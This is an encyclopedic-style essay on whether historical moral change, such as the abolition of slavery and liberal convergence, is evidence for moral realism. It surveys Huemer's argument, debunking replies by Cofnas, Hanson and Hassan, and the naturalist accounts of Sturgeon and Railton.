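# Historical moral change as evidence about moral truth

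## What moral change could be evidence for

Moral change is any shift in a society's moral beliefs or practices, for better or worse. Over the last few centuries, many societies outlawed slavery, gave women the vote, largely gave up judicial torture and began to give some weight to the interests of animals. Philosophers disagree about what this history is evidence for. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, and that people can know them. Some realists think the history of morality is partly one of people finding such truths. Other philosophers explain the same changes by self-interest, wealth, power or chance, and see no need to appeal to moral truths.

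Slavery is the standard example. In 1780 it was legal in much of the world. Vermont's constitution had prohibited it in 1777, and in 1780 Pennsylvania adopted a gradual scheme that would free the children of slaves when they turned 28, according to the University of Idaho's *Emancipation timeline*. Mauritania, usually listed as the last state to abolish slavery, did so in 1981. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, treats it as settled that slavery is now illegal in every country.

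After 1981, no state's law recognised ownership of people, but abolishing ownership is different from making enslavement a crime. Schwarz and Allain (2021), in *Antislavery in domestic legislation*, reviewed the laws of all 193 United Nations members and found that 94 appear to have no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade. Afghanistan is also a recent exception to abolition, or close to one. Its 1923 constitution abolished slavery, but the penal code that the Taliban government circulated to the courts in January 2026 mentions slaves twice and, as Clark (2026) reports in *Inside the Islamic Emirate's Penal Code*, allows a master to beat one. Some sources in ReliefWeb's *COI Query* conclude that the code indirectly authorises slavery.

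In many places, practice changed later than law. Almost 100 countries still had large-scale forced labour at the end of the Second World War, 31 had it in 1975 and nine in 2024, according to Our World in Data figures in Human Progress' *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor*. *Tracking historical progress against slavery and forced labor* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Roser, 2026) bases that series on expert ratings of conditions on the ground, because legal rules and real practices often differ. Both laws and labour practices are only indirect evidence of what people thought about slavery, and the change in what people thought matters most to the argument about moral truth.

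### Three inferences

Suppose attitudes did change about as much as the law did. Someone might infer three things from this trend: that there are moral facts, that the trend reveals some of them (for instance, that slavery is wrong), and that it shows which moral view people will or should hold next. Each inference can fail even if the one before it holds, and the first can fail even if the trend is real. People often make all three at once when they argue that the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts morally) has widened for centuries, so animals must be next.

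A trend that looks like moral progress can be explained without appealing to moral truth. Behaviour can improve a great deal with no change in values. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas 2019) gives the example of the murder rate in the United States, which fell by about half from the 1990s, mainly because of better policing and social controls. Nobody supposes that Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly in that time. Values can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the new values are true.

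Even if the trend established that there are knowable moral facts, it would not establish that the beliefs that spread are the true ones. Realism requires only that some moral beliefs amount to knowledge, and Huemer, a realist, allows that these may be a small minority. A single reform can also fit many principles. *Moral progress*, a survey by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), lists several standards that philosophers have used to judge moral change, including total happiness, the share of actions that respect other people as ends in themselves, the width of the moral circle, and Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a government should secure for its citizens. Abolition plausibly counts as an improvement by all of these standards, so it does little to show which of them, if any, is correct.

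Someone who has the content right so far may still not see the next step. A person can know that all human beings are moral equals without knowing whether animals have moral standing, or whether forests and rivers do, as some philosophers have argued. Huemer gives the example of John Locke, who saw that it was wrong to persecute people for their religion but still refused toleration to atheists. Extending a trend also requires describing its direction, and more than one description may fit. Neither "fewer prohibitions" nor "more prohibitions" covers both kinds of change that Sauer and colleagues point out. Lending at interest and interracial marriage used to be considered wrong in many places and no longer are, while workplace sexism used to be considered morally neutral and is now considered wrong.

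Someone could forecast what people will believe about morality even if there were no moral facts. If prosperity makes people more tolerant, an economist could predict more tolerance from growth figures. Only a forecast of what is *true* depends on the two earlier inferences. A correct forecast of opinion in 2100 would not settle whether the people of 2100 were right.

### Definitions

Moral progress is moral change that is an improvement by a stated standard. Women's suffrage is an example if the standard is equal political standing. Calling it progress compares the present with the past, and the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) notes that one can do so and still criticise the inequalities that remain between men and women. Some philosophers want a narrower definition. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count only improvements that come from the exercise or improvement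 of human moral powers, and Musschenga and Meynen (2017) deny that an architect makes progress by changing a design at random and happening to improve it. The broader definition is safer for asking what moral changes are evidence for, because the narrower ones already include a claim about what caused the changes.

Convergence is the narrowing of moral differences between societies over time. Brazil and Britain had opposite laws on slavery in 1860 and now agree, so their laws converged. If both had changed but stayed equally far apart, there would have been moral change without convergence.

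Moral realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalist realists think they are natural facts, for instance about well-being, which can have causes and effects. If the injustice of slavery consists partly in the harm it does to slaves, then that injustice can help cause a revolt. Non-naturalist realists think moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing, so people must know them by reason or intuition, somewhat as they know that seven is prime. Antirealists think there are no attitude-independent moral truths, or none that anyone can know. An antirealist may detest slavery and campaign against it while denying that this attitude reflects any fact beyond human attitudes.

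A truth-tracking process is a way of forming beliefs that tends to produce true ones because they are true. For example, geologists' methods give an age of about 4.5 billion years for the Earth because the Earth is about that old. A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. Natural selection, for instance, could explain why most parents feel a special duty to their own children, whether or not the duty is real, because ancestors who felt it left more surviving offspring. Such an explanation takes away a reason for trusting the belief, though the belief may still be true.

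One natural way to test whether a moral belief tracks the truth is to ask whether people would still hold it if it were false. But many realists think that basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic. If so, there is no possible situation in which "slavery is wrong" is false, and the question has no clear answer. Cofnas is aware of this problem and instead asks whether the belief can be completely explained without mentioning that it is true.

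### Weighing rival explanations

The usual argument from moral change to moral facts is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts the hypothesis that best explains an observation. A doctor who infers measles from a rash reasons this way. In the moral case, the observation is the moral change, and one explanation of it includes moral facts. The survey article *Moral Explanations* gives as an example the claim that the injustice of slavery helped end it.

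It may seem that only naturalists can talk like this, since moral facts that cause nothing could hardly have ended slavery. Huemer replies that an explanation need not cite a cause. It is enough, on one account, that the first fact makes the second more probable than it would otherwise have been. This suggests putting the whole argument in terms of probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(trend given realism) ÷ P(trend given the rival)

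The prior odds are the odds of realism against the rival before one considers the trend, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each P is the probability of seeing such a trend if that hypothesis is true. Start from even odds, 1 to 1, and suppose that the trend has a probability of 0.6 given realism and 0.5 given the rival. The ratio is 1.2, and the probability of realism rises from 50% only to about 55%. If the rival gives the trend a probability of 0.06 instead, the ratio is 10 and realism rises to about 91%. (This treats the two hypotheses as the only ones. With several rivals, the number to divide by is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with.)

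| P(trend given realism) | P(trend given the rival) | Ratio | Realism, starting from 50% | Realism, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 16.7 | 94% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 3.3 | 77% | 45% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute is largely over the second probability. Raising the first from 0.6 to 1 moves realism only from 91% to 94%, whereas raising the second from 0.06 to 0.5 removes nearly all the support. Huemer in effect argues that the second probability is tiny, because so many changes in one direction would be a large coincidence if no one were discovering anything. Cofnas argues that ordinary motives would push most societies the same way anyway. If convergence is equally likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and convergence supports neither. Cofnas adds that people's views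 will then depend partly on what they believed beforehand, as the last column illustrates.

Many antirealists have argued that disagreement between cultures about basic moral questions is evidence for their view, because such disagreement is more likely if there are no moral facts to find. But on each hypothesis, the probabilities of disagreement and of its absence add up to one. So if disagreement is more likely on antirealism than on realism, its absence must be more likely on realism. An antirealist who counts disagreement as evidence for antirealism must therefore count agreement, where it turns up, as evidence for realism. Cofnas avoids this commitment by denying that antirealism leads us to expect disagreement.

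However, the first number is less secure than it looks. Realism alone might make it likely that societies converge on some set of values, but the trend is towards liberal values, in Huemer's broad sense of moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. To expect that trend, a realist must also think it reasonably likely that liberal values are the true ones. Suppose the chance of convergence on the truth is 0.6, the chance that the truth is liberal is one in three, and a realist would otherwise have no reason to expect this trend. The probability of the trend given realism is then 0.2, as in the last row of the table. Huemer recognises that liberal values must be plausible candidates for the truth before anyone looks at the history, and he argues that they are because liberalism is a coherent outlook.

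The likelihood ratios for separate reforms can be multiplied only if the reforms are independent of one another on each hypothesis. In that case, ten reforms with a ratio of 1.2 each would give a combined ratio of about 6. But if the same growth in wealth led to several of them, those reforms are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

### The circularity problem

Calling the trend progress relies on present moral beliefs. A defender of slavery in 1850 who could have seen the next 150 years would have looked at the same facts and called much of the change decline. Sauer and colleagues note that many philosophers start from examples of progress that they expect most readers to accept, then ask how the progress came about. Critics object that this presupposes the status quo. The problem is worse when progress is used as evidence for moral truth. If people trust their values because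 history led to them, and think history went well because it led to their values, their reasoning is circular. Huemer grants the sceptic that it seems illegitimate to vouch for a culture's reliability with beliefs that came from that culture. A realist can avoid the crudest version of this circularity by describing the evidence neutrally, as convergence on certain values, without calling it improvement. But the realist must then justify the assumption that those values were likely to be the true ones, and a critic will ask whether that assumption would have seemed plausible in 1780.

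### The main positions

Huemer, a non-naturalist, holds that societies have converged on liberal values because people have slowly, and with many errors, come to recognise that those values are correct. Naturalist realists can say that a practice's injustice is a natural fact about how it treats people, and that this fact helps to end the practice. Cofnas explains the convergence by self-interest and empathy, neither of which, on his account, tracks moral truth. Buchanan and Powell hold that human moral psychology becomes more inclusive as conditions grow less harsh and outsiders stop looking like a threat. Jeroen Hopster attributes convergence to shared experience and global exchange, and thinks it partly an accident that the resulting culture is fairly liberal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes the pragmatist Philip Kitcher's view that progress is solving the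 problems that arise when people live together, and that there are no objective values for it to approach. Some cultural relativists deny that any common standard could make one society's morality better than another's, so they see moral change but no progress to explain.

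## The case that liberal convergence shows moral discovery

Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* replies to philosophers who doubt that anyone has moral knowledge because of where moral beliefs come from. Some of these sceptics trace moral beliefs to emotions, others to culture or natural selection. Huemer thinks that pointing to emotion alone does little to support their case, because anger at a theft might be a good way of detecting injustice. The sceptic has to add that the anger comes from culture or genes, and that neither is a guide to what is unjust. Huemer accepts that culture and genes explain much of what people believe about right and wrong, but he denies that they can explain why so many societies have become more liberal.

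### The trend and its three marks

Huemer lists nine issues on which he thinks attitudes have moved in a liberal direction: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. Because his argument is about beliefs, he looks for signs that people used to think differently as well as act differently. Alexander of Macedon and Peter I of Russia earned the title "the Great" by conquest, and people today would more likely call such leaders criminals. In 1804 Aaron Burr, the sitting vice president of the United States, killed the former Treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton in a duel over disparaging remarks. Aristotle described the just capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Decolonisation is a weaker example. Huemer says that Genghis Khan would have had someone like Gandhi executed, and that the British Empire collapsed because the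 British had more of a conscience than earlier conquerors. But Britain was also deep in debt after the Second World War.

Huemer gives three reasons for thinking that this trend is not random. One is that the changes cohere. He contrasts them with "schliberalism", an invented view on which fetuses have rights, pleasure is good and breaking promises is permissible. Those claims are unrelated, whereas moral equality, individual dignity and opposition to violence fit together. His other two reasons are that the changes have gone in the same direction for centuries and that they have reached nearly every society.

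These marks make independent drift very unlikely. If attitudes on each of the nine issues were equally likely to move either way, and moved independently, the chance that all nine would become more liberal would be 1 in 512. But if a single cause moved all nine together, and was as likely to push one way as the other, the chance would be 1 in 2. So the marks are evidence that something connects the changes, which could be people's recognition of moral truth or something else.

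Scott Alexander's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) describes a change in fashion that has all three marks but no connection with truth. Louis XIV and the Yongle Emperor dressed far more ornately than Charles de Gaulle and Mao Zedong. The move towards plain clothes was coherent, lasted for centuries and happened nearly everywhere, but nobody infers that plain clothes are objectively correct. A likely explanation is that ornate clothes stopped being a sign of wealth once ordinary people could afford them.

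The dialogue also questions how much the worldwide reach of liberal values proves. Important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria wear neckties, mostly because the fashion spread from one country to another. India likewise has a parliament partly because Britain had one. If countries copy one another, 190 liberal countries provide far fewer than 190 independent pieces of evidence. Huemer's argument could still hold despite this copying, since astronomers in Japan and Egypt also got much of their astronomy from other countries. But it would then depend on why the first societies became liberal and why the others, once they had the choice, stayed liberal. Persistence has a similar weakness as evidence, since a European in 1750 could have looked back on three centuries of expanding colonial rule and taken colonialism for a moral discovery.

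### The trilemma for evolutionary explanations

Some sceptics think natural selection gave people their particular moral values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce. Huemer says these sceptics have three options for explaining liberalism.

It is hard to explain liberal values as evolutionary adaptations, because they became common only in the last few centuries, after humans had had some 200,000 years to evolve them.

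Evolutionary debunkers can say that liberal values are not adaptive. This would explain why most people in the past were illiberal, but not why liberal values have spread since. Huemer welcomes this option because it casts doubt on the older values but not on the liberal ones.

Or they can say that liberal values have only recently become adaptive. Huemer replies that the change was much too fast for that. Laws segregating black and white Americans ended in the 1960s, and there is no reason to think racists then began having fewer children than other people.

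A sceptic might reply that the environment changed while the genes stayed the same, perhaps because people are disposed to be harsh when life is insecure and tolerant when it is comfortable. Huemer objects that aristocrats were comfortable, yet they were the ones who oppressed everybody else. If the disposition responds instead to the wealth of the whole society, he says, natural selection had no opportunity to produce it, because until recently nearly all human societies were poor.

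This reply seems too quick, since in new conditions a disposition can have effects that natural selection never favoured. As Slate Star Codex jokes, nobody looks for the gene that makes people take a plane when they are in a hurry and a bus when they are short of money. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that rich societies have much lower fertility than poor ones, even when rich people within a society have about as many children as their neighbours. A society's wealth can therefore affect behaviour in a way that an individual's wealth does not, which also weakens the point about aristocrats. The trilemma is a good argument against the idea that liberal values are themselves adaptations, but a much weaker one against the idea that an evolved psychology produces them when conditions become easier.

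### The charge of coincidence

Culture can change much faster than genes, so it may seem to explain moral change better, but Huemer wants to know why the culture itself changed. He agrees that most people today think slavery is wrong because their culture taught them so. Historians can often explain such a cultural change in a single country. Abraham Lincoln, for example, issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win the Civil War. It raised the morale of Union troops and weakened the South by encouraging slaves to escape, and the Union's victory then made it enforceable. Huemer accepts this explanation for the United States, but objects that slavery also ended in countries that had no Lincoln and no civil war.

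A broader explanation might be that slavery suited farming economies but not industrial ones. Huemer thinks this also relies on a coincidence, because separate factors would have to explain why women got the vote, why torture came to seem less useful, and why war lost its glory, all in roughly the same period and in line with one moral outlook.

The charge is fair against a collection of separate explanations, but not against a single cause that would affect many issues at once. Hanson proposes growing wealth as such a cause, and Cofnas and Hopster also propose causes that would affect more than one reform. If one of them is right, no coincidence remains for moral truth to explain. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas's explanation defeats Huemer's case for non-natural moral facts. But he thinks convergence could still support the view that moral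 truths are truths about enlightened self-interest. These truths would depend on what people want, so Arvan's view is realist only in a looser sense than Huemer's.

Huemer himself thinks that some trends have nothing to do with moral truth. Liberal democracies have moved strongly towards regulation and the redistribution of wealth in recent decades, but Huemer (2018), in *Debunking leftward progress*, denies that this makes either objectively good. He argues that these trends differ from earlier moral progress in ways that allow a satisfying explanation without moral truth. Huemer is a libertarian, so he is debunking a trend he opposes. His reasons may still be good, but a social democrat could count the welfare state as one more moral discovery, and the direction of the trend would not settle which of them was right.

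### How reformers move a society towards the truth

In his own explanation, Huemer assumes that people have a general capacity for a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on observation, such as arithmetic), and that this capacity sometimes gives them true moral beliefs, or reliable intuitions. It is fallible, and it competes with emotions, desires and upbringing. In early societies, these other influences led nearly everyone badly astray.

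Some people are less biased than others, so at any given time a few will notice a moral error that most of their contemporaries miss. They will rarely see the whole truth, because departing a little from the views of one's society is much easier than departing a lot. A medieval European could more easily have concluded that only terrible crimes deserve death than that no crime does, even if the second view is the true one. This is how Huemer explains why Locke, in 1689, refused to tolerate atheists, who he thought could not be bound by promises and oaths. Tolerating them was too far from the norms of his society. Once people were used to tolerating every religion, tolerating atheists was a smaller change, and later reformers could make it.

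The reformers also have to persuade other people, and Huemer thinks they have two advantages. They tend to be more rational than their opponents, since it took some rationality to notice the error, so they do better in debate. They also tend to have more influence, because people who notice such errors are more likely to be writers, professors or political leaders. In his example, a talented writer who wants more tolerance of homosexuality will change more minds than a steelworker who wants attitudes to stay as they are. Each generation of reformers starts where the last one finished, so a society can get from terrible values to fairly decent ones in a few centuries without anyone having to see very far ahead.

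The claim about influence fits poorly with some of Huemer's own evidence. His examples of illiberal opinion include Aristotle on slavery and Friedrich Nietzsche and Émile Zola on the value of war, and all three were more talented than most writers. Intellectuals' influence can spread false beliefs as well as true ones, so the explanation depends on influential people being, on average, closer to the moral truth than others. Huemer supports this mainly by saying that moral insight goes with intelligence and reflectiveness.

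He also argues that liberal beliefs do not look like products of bias. Given evolution and culture, we would expect people to favour their own group, admire successful conquest and hate adultery, especially by women. Liberal values go against all three tendencies. Leviticus makes adultery punishable by death, but in most Western countries it is now at most grounds for divorce. However, whether an idea goes against bias depends partly on who holds it. Believing in moral equality went against a slave owner's interests but not a slave's.

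Another objection is that the account is hard to test. Olof Leffler, in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, points out that it does not predict when, or in which society, reformers will discover a particular truth. Someone who has grasped a moral truth and someone who has adopted a falsehood may also seem exactly alike, to themselves and to observers. An economic explanation is easier to test. If trade makes countries more peaceful, for instance, peace should increase where trade does. Part of Huemer's account could perhaps be tested in a similar way. If early reformers were less biased than their opponents, they should also have been right more often about factual questions of their day unrelated to the reform.

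Hanson has an objection to the steadiness of the trend. Huemer emphasises that the change in values is "not a random walk". Hanson replies that a rational learner's estimates should be a random walk. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that slavery is wrong and expects to find it more likely next year. She already knows which way the evidence will point, so she should raise her estimate now. She can allow an even chance of going up to 80% or down to 40%, but the average has to be 60%:

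expected estimate tomorrow = estimate today

A long movement in one direction therefore looks unlike ideal learning, but Huemer is not describing ideal learners. If people dislike moving far from accepted views, they will approach the truth in a series of small steps in the same direction. Richard Feynman described something similar in physics. He said that after Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge slightly too low, estimates rose gradually for years because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from his. Hanson's point shows that a steady trend is not itself a sign of rational learning, but people could still have been learning.

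### How injustice could explain abolition

For Huemer, as a non-naturalist, the injustice of slavery can explain abolition only by making it predictable. His explanation has five steps:

1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So it was probable that people would eventually come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
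5. So it was probable that people would eventually abolish slavery.

Steps 1 and 4 are regularities about human beings, and the moral fact comes in at step 2. That fact affects what we should expect, though it does not act on anyone's brain. If slavery were perfectly just, we would expect, given step 1, that people would keep accepting it or return to it.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 1. A Roman slave owner could have accepted steps 1 and 4, replaced step 2 with "slavery is just", and predicted that slavery would last. That prediction failed, which is evidence against the slave owner's combination of beliefs, but not against someone who rejects step 1 and thinks that moral beliefs change for reasons unconnected with their truth. Huemer supports step 1 with an account of reformers that assumes some people can recognise moral truths.

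If moral facts cause nothing, not even people's beliefs about them, how could anyone recognise them? Huemer answers that mathematics raises the same question, since numbers cause nothing either and people still know a great deal about them. If he is right, the fact that moral truths cause nothing does not show that they are unknowable. This is an effective reply to anyone who accepts such knowledge in mathematics and objects only to moral knowledge. It does not show that people have moral knowledge, and Huemer leaves open how a priori knowledge works in either case.

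### The comparison with science and mathematics

Huemer says that the history of morality looks like the history of other subjects with facts to find. Early societies disagreed about nature as well as about morals. In one ancient Egyptian account, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois said that a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Beliefs later became more subtle and technical, and societies that learned of the new theories and the evidence for them slowly came to agree.

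He uses the same comparison to answer the worry that most people who grew up in a slave society would have accepted slavery. Most people believe the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts say so, and trusting the local experts would have misled them in nearly every earlier society. Huemer says they still know the Earth's age, because their own society has a reliable way of measuring it. Similarly, someone who learned only from other people that slavery is wrong can know that it is, if their culture reached that view through a reliable process.

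Growing subtlety, one part of the comparison, is poor evidence of truth. Huemer observes that recent work by the philosopher Judith Thomson is more technical than Plato's discussion of the good, but astrology also became very technical. Early disagreement followed by convergence is better evidence, though the spread of a fashion would produce the same pattern.

Science and morality differ most in how people settle disputes. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan 2019) develops a point made by the antirealist J. L. Mackie. Scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what sort of evidence would settle it. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to empathy, but they do not agree about how much any of these proves. Mathematicians, like scientists, have an agreed method, since they can check a proof line by line. Thomas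 Nagel, a realist, replies that standards of good reasoning are open to dispute in science too. But geologists still came to agree on the age of the Earth by measuring rocks. Huemer admits that liberalism did not win by scientific investigation, and he offers no comparable method, only the general claim that reason had some influence.

### Earlier arguments from convergence

Singer (1981) saw a sign of moral truth in the direction of history before Huemer did. He took the title of *The expanding circle* from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote that benevolence at first covers only the family, then a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. In Singer's account, altruism began as a genetically based drive to protect relatives and members of one's community. But people also had to justify their conduct to the community as a whole, which required reasons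 that did not favour any one member. Once people reason this way, they can ask why the reasons should stop at the border of their own group. Singer thinks the consistent answer is to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. He asks whether the movement from group loyalty to a universal point of view is an accident of history or "the direction in which our capacity to reason leads us".

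Singer explains more definitely than Huemer why reason would push in one particular direction. His circle also includes animals, while Huemer defines liberalism by the equality of persons. But the crucial step in his argument is open to question, because someone can notice that outsiders have interests like his own and still care more about his own group without making any error of logic. Singer has to show that reason requires impartiality beyond the group, and the fact that many people have become more impartial does not show this.

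David Brink, a realist writing in 1989, counted a change in moral views as evidence only if it came after people had become better informed and reflected on the practice. When views of a practice such as slavery changed in this way, they nearly always went from approval to disapproval. Brink called such changes defeasible evidence of progress, meaning evidence that other facts could outweigh. His restriction is sensible because it excludes people who changed their minds under threat or to fit in. It also makes the evidence harder to collect, because one cannot tell from the date of a law why people changed their minds.

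In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith used past moral agreement to answer the argument that moral disagreement counts against realism. He pointed out that people had once disagreed just as stubbornly about slavery, workers' rights, women's rights and democracy, and that moral argument had helped to end those disagreements. He inferred that reasonable people could also come to agree about the questions that still divide them. He also said that the best explanation of why argument tends to produce agreement is that people are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths".

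Hassan counts Derek Parfit among the many philosophers who have argued that realism is in trouble if some moral disagreements would survive full information and perfect rationality. On this view, the relevant question is whether ideal thinkers would agree. The history of real people is only indirect evidence of that, because they are neither fully informed nor fully rational. Smith's induction is an attempt to infer from this history that ideal thinkers would agree.

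### Agreement that does not come from good arguments

Hassan grants Smith that moral views have converged and asks what produced the agreement. An argument can persuade people for reasons unrelated to its quality. Speakers may win because they are eloquent or good-looking. In one experiment he cites, young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair offer from an attractive woman. People also dislike standing out. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. They saw very different movements at first, but their reports grew more similar once they had to describe what they saw to a group. Some people, such as members of a colonised minority, may also have had little chance to answer their rulers' arguments.

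Agreement can also come about without argument. People increasingly use the same phones and wear the same brands of trainers. A group may want a shared rule without much caring which one, as a football team needs its players in one colour. Rulers can penalise disagreement. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert, and Scandinavian nobles had political and financial reasons to become Christians. Their descendants could then sincerely hold the beliefs their ancestors had adopted for advantage. Hassan notes that Smith himself wrote only that old disagreements ended *inter alia*, "among other things", through moral argument, which leaves open how much argument contributed.

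These examples are a better reply to Smith than to Huemer. Fear of standing out explains why people in one room agree, but not why many countries became more liberal on many issues. Hassan recognises this and turns to larger-scale explanations, such as the philosopher Shaun Nichols's suggestion that norms survive better when they fit people's emotional responses. Hassan says the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine the realist's argument. This claim seems too strong, since a doctor can reasonably diagnose measles even though other illnesses could have caused the rash. The objection's force depends on how likely the alternative explanations are, and Nichols complained in 2004 that there were too many good ones and too little historical evidence to choose between them.

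Hassan's more modest conclusion is convincing. A realist who uses convergence as evidence has to show from the historical record that people changed their views mainly because of good arguments, and only secondarily because of pressure, persuasion and imitation. Huemer describes how this could have happened, but he does not trace the process through the abolition of slavery, or any of his other eight issues, in enough detail to show that it did.

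### Whether the reasons were available to earlier people

Huemer writes as though moral truth is fixed and societies slowly approach it. Thomas Nagel is also a realist, but in *Moral feelings, moral reality, and moral progress* (2023) he thinks some moral truths have a history. On his view, a moral truth consists in people having reasons to act in certain ways, and those reasons must be accessible to the people they apply to, so a reason that nobody in a society could have understood was not yet a reason for them.

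Nagel treats freedom of expression and slavery differently. The case for a right to free expression depends on the idea that a government is legitimate only if the governed consent to it. Nagel thinks that people in the pre-modern world had no such idea, so they were not overlooking a right that already existed. But he holds that slavery was wrong "all along", and he finds it hard to believe that the ancient Greeks could not have sensed something sickening about it.

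Huemer and Nagel would therefore describe Locke's refusal to tolerate atheists differently. Huemer would say that the truth already applied to Locke, but his culture made it hard for him to see. Nagel would first ask whether Locke could have grasped the reasons for tolerating atheists with the ideas he had. If he could, he made a mistake. If he could not, the later change did not correct an error, and it gives less support to the view that societies are converging on a fixed moral truth.

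In *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, a review of the book, Setiya (2023) wonders what is at stake in this way of putting things. One could say instead, as Nagel considers in a footnote, that the truth was there all along and that people who lacked the concepts were not to blame for missing it. The choice does matter for the argument from history. If changes such as the rise of nation-states both create new moral truths and lead people to believe them, Nagel would expect agreement on human rights, but so would someone who thinks that similar institutions simply produce similar opinions.

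Nagel's realism also has less support than one might hope. The philosopher John Cottingham, in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress*, asks what makes these truths about reasons true. Nagel answers that nothing does, and that they are "just true in themselves". Cottingham finds this too abrupt and thinks it comes close to mere assertion. Huemer can at least point to the trend as evidence for his realism, whereas Nagel assumes realism and uses it to interpret the history. His book therefore offers a way of understanding moral progress but little independent reason to believe that moral truths lie behind it.

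## The case that injustice itself causes moral change

Huemer's explanation of abolition requires people to recognise moral truths that have no effects of their own. Naturalist realists can offer the more direct explanation that injustice itself can cause resentment, resistance and reform, even among people who have never thought about justice.

### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's test

Gilbert Harman denied that moral facts explain any observation. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he compared two cases. In the first, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this observation includes a proton, so the observation is evidence of one. In the second, someone sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks it is wrong. To explain that reaction, Harman said, we need only the burning cat and the observer's psychology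 and upbringing. He could see no way for the wrongness itself to affect anyone's eyes or brain.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 with a counterfactual test. He asked whether the observer would have reacted the same way if the act had not been wrong. For the act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. The children might, for example, have been burning a straw model, and then the observer would not have been horrified. So the wrongness does seem to affect the observer's reaction.

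Sturgeon also used the example of opposition to slavery. Slavery was ancient and existed throughout the New World, but widespread moral opposition to it first appeared in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. One standard explanation, which Sturgeon admitted was controversial, is that slavery in British and French America drew more opposition because it was morally much worse than earlier slavery or slavery in Latin America.

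Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit and skids off a bend. If she had not been breaking the limit, she would have been driving more slowly and would not have skidded, so the illegality of her driving passes the test. But the car skidded because of its speed, not because speeding was illegal. In the same way, wrongness might pass only because it always comes with cruelty or suffering, which cause the effects. To answer Harman properly, a realist has to describe how injustice itself could cause some of them.

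### Railton on interests and rightness

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the most detailed description. It begins with what is good for one person. Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, history and circumstances, an unlimited imagination and no faults in his reasoning about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want to want if he were back in Lonnie's position, and chooses clear fluids.

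Railton calls this Lonnie's *objectified* interest. The facts about Lonnie's body and situation that lead Lonnie-Plus to his choice are Lonnie's *objective* interest, and they are what makes clear fluids good for him. Lonnie-Plus is only a device for picking those facts out. This gives a definition:

X is good for a person if and only if X would satisfy one of that person's objective interests.

Interests in this sense can change what people want without their noticing. Lonnie happens to see a sign for 7-Up, buys some because it is familiar, and feels better. After a few more similar trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never know why they help. Railton thinks people learn a good deal about their interests this way, but he considers the process unreliable because someone may never discover some of their most basic interests, and a culture can teach people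 to want things that are bad for them.

Moral rightness extends the idea from one person to everyone:

An arrangement is morally right to the degree that fully informed, rational people would approve of it if they counted the interests of everyone affected equally.

This is a form of consequentialism, and Railton says openly that his argument presupposes it.

Railton thinks a fact about what *ought* to be the case can explain an event. His example is a roof that collapsed because, with so much snow, the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight instead of two by six. "Ought" here refers to what a roof needs to stay up, and roofs that don't meet that standard tend to collapse. Railton thinks societies that fall short of the moral standard also tend to get into trouble.

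### How neglected interests produce reform

When a society gives little weight to a group's interests, members of the group are likely to be dissatisfied. Under some conditions they and their allies will pressure the society, and its practices and norms may then give the group's interests more weight. Railton's examples include revolts against the feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. The protesters did not necessarily have a new moral vision. Many revolts began when rulers took away customary rights and people wanted them back.

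Neglected people may lose morale, feel alienated and obey less readily even in a society that everyone believes to be just. Their discontent then helps to explain why they later come to think the society unjust. If Railton is right, injustice has effects before anyone believes it exists, and Harman's appeal to psychology and upbringing leaves out part of the explanation.

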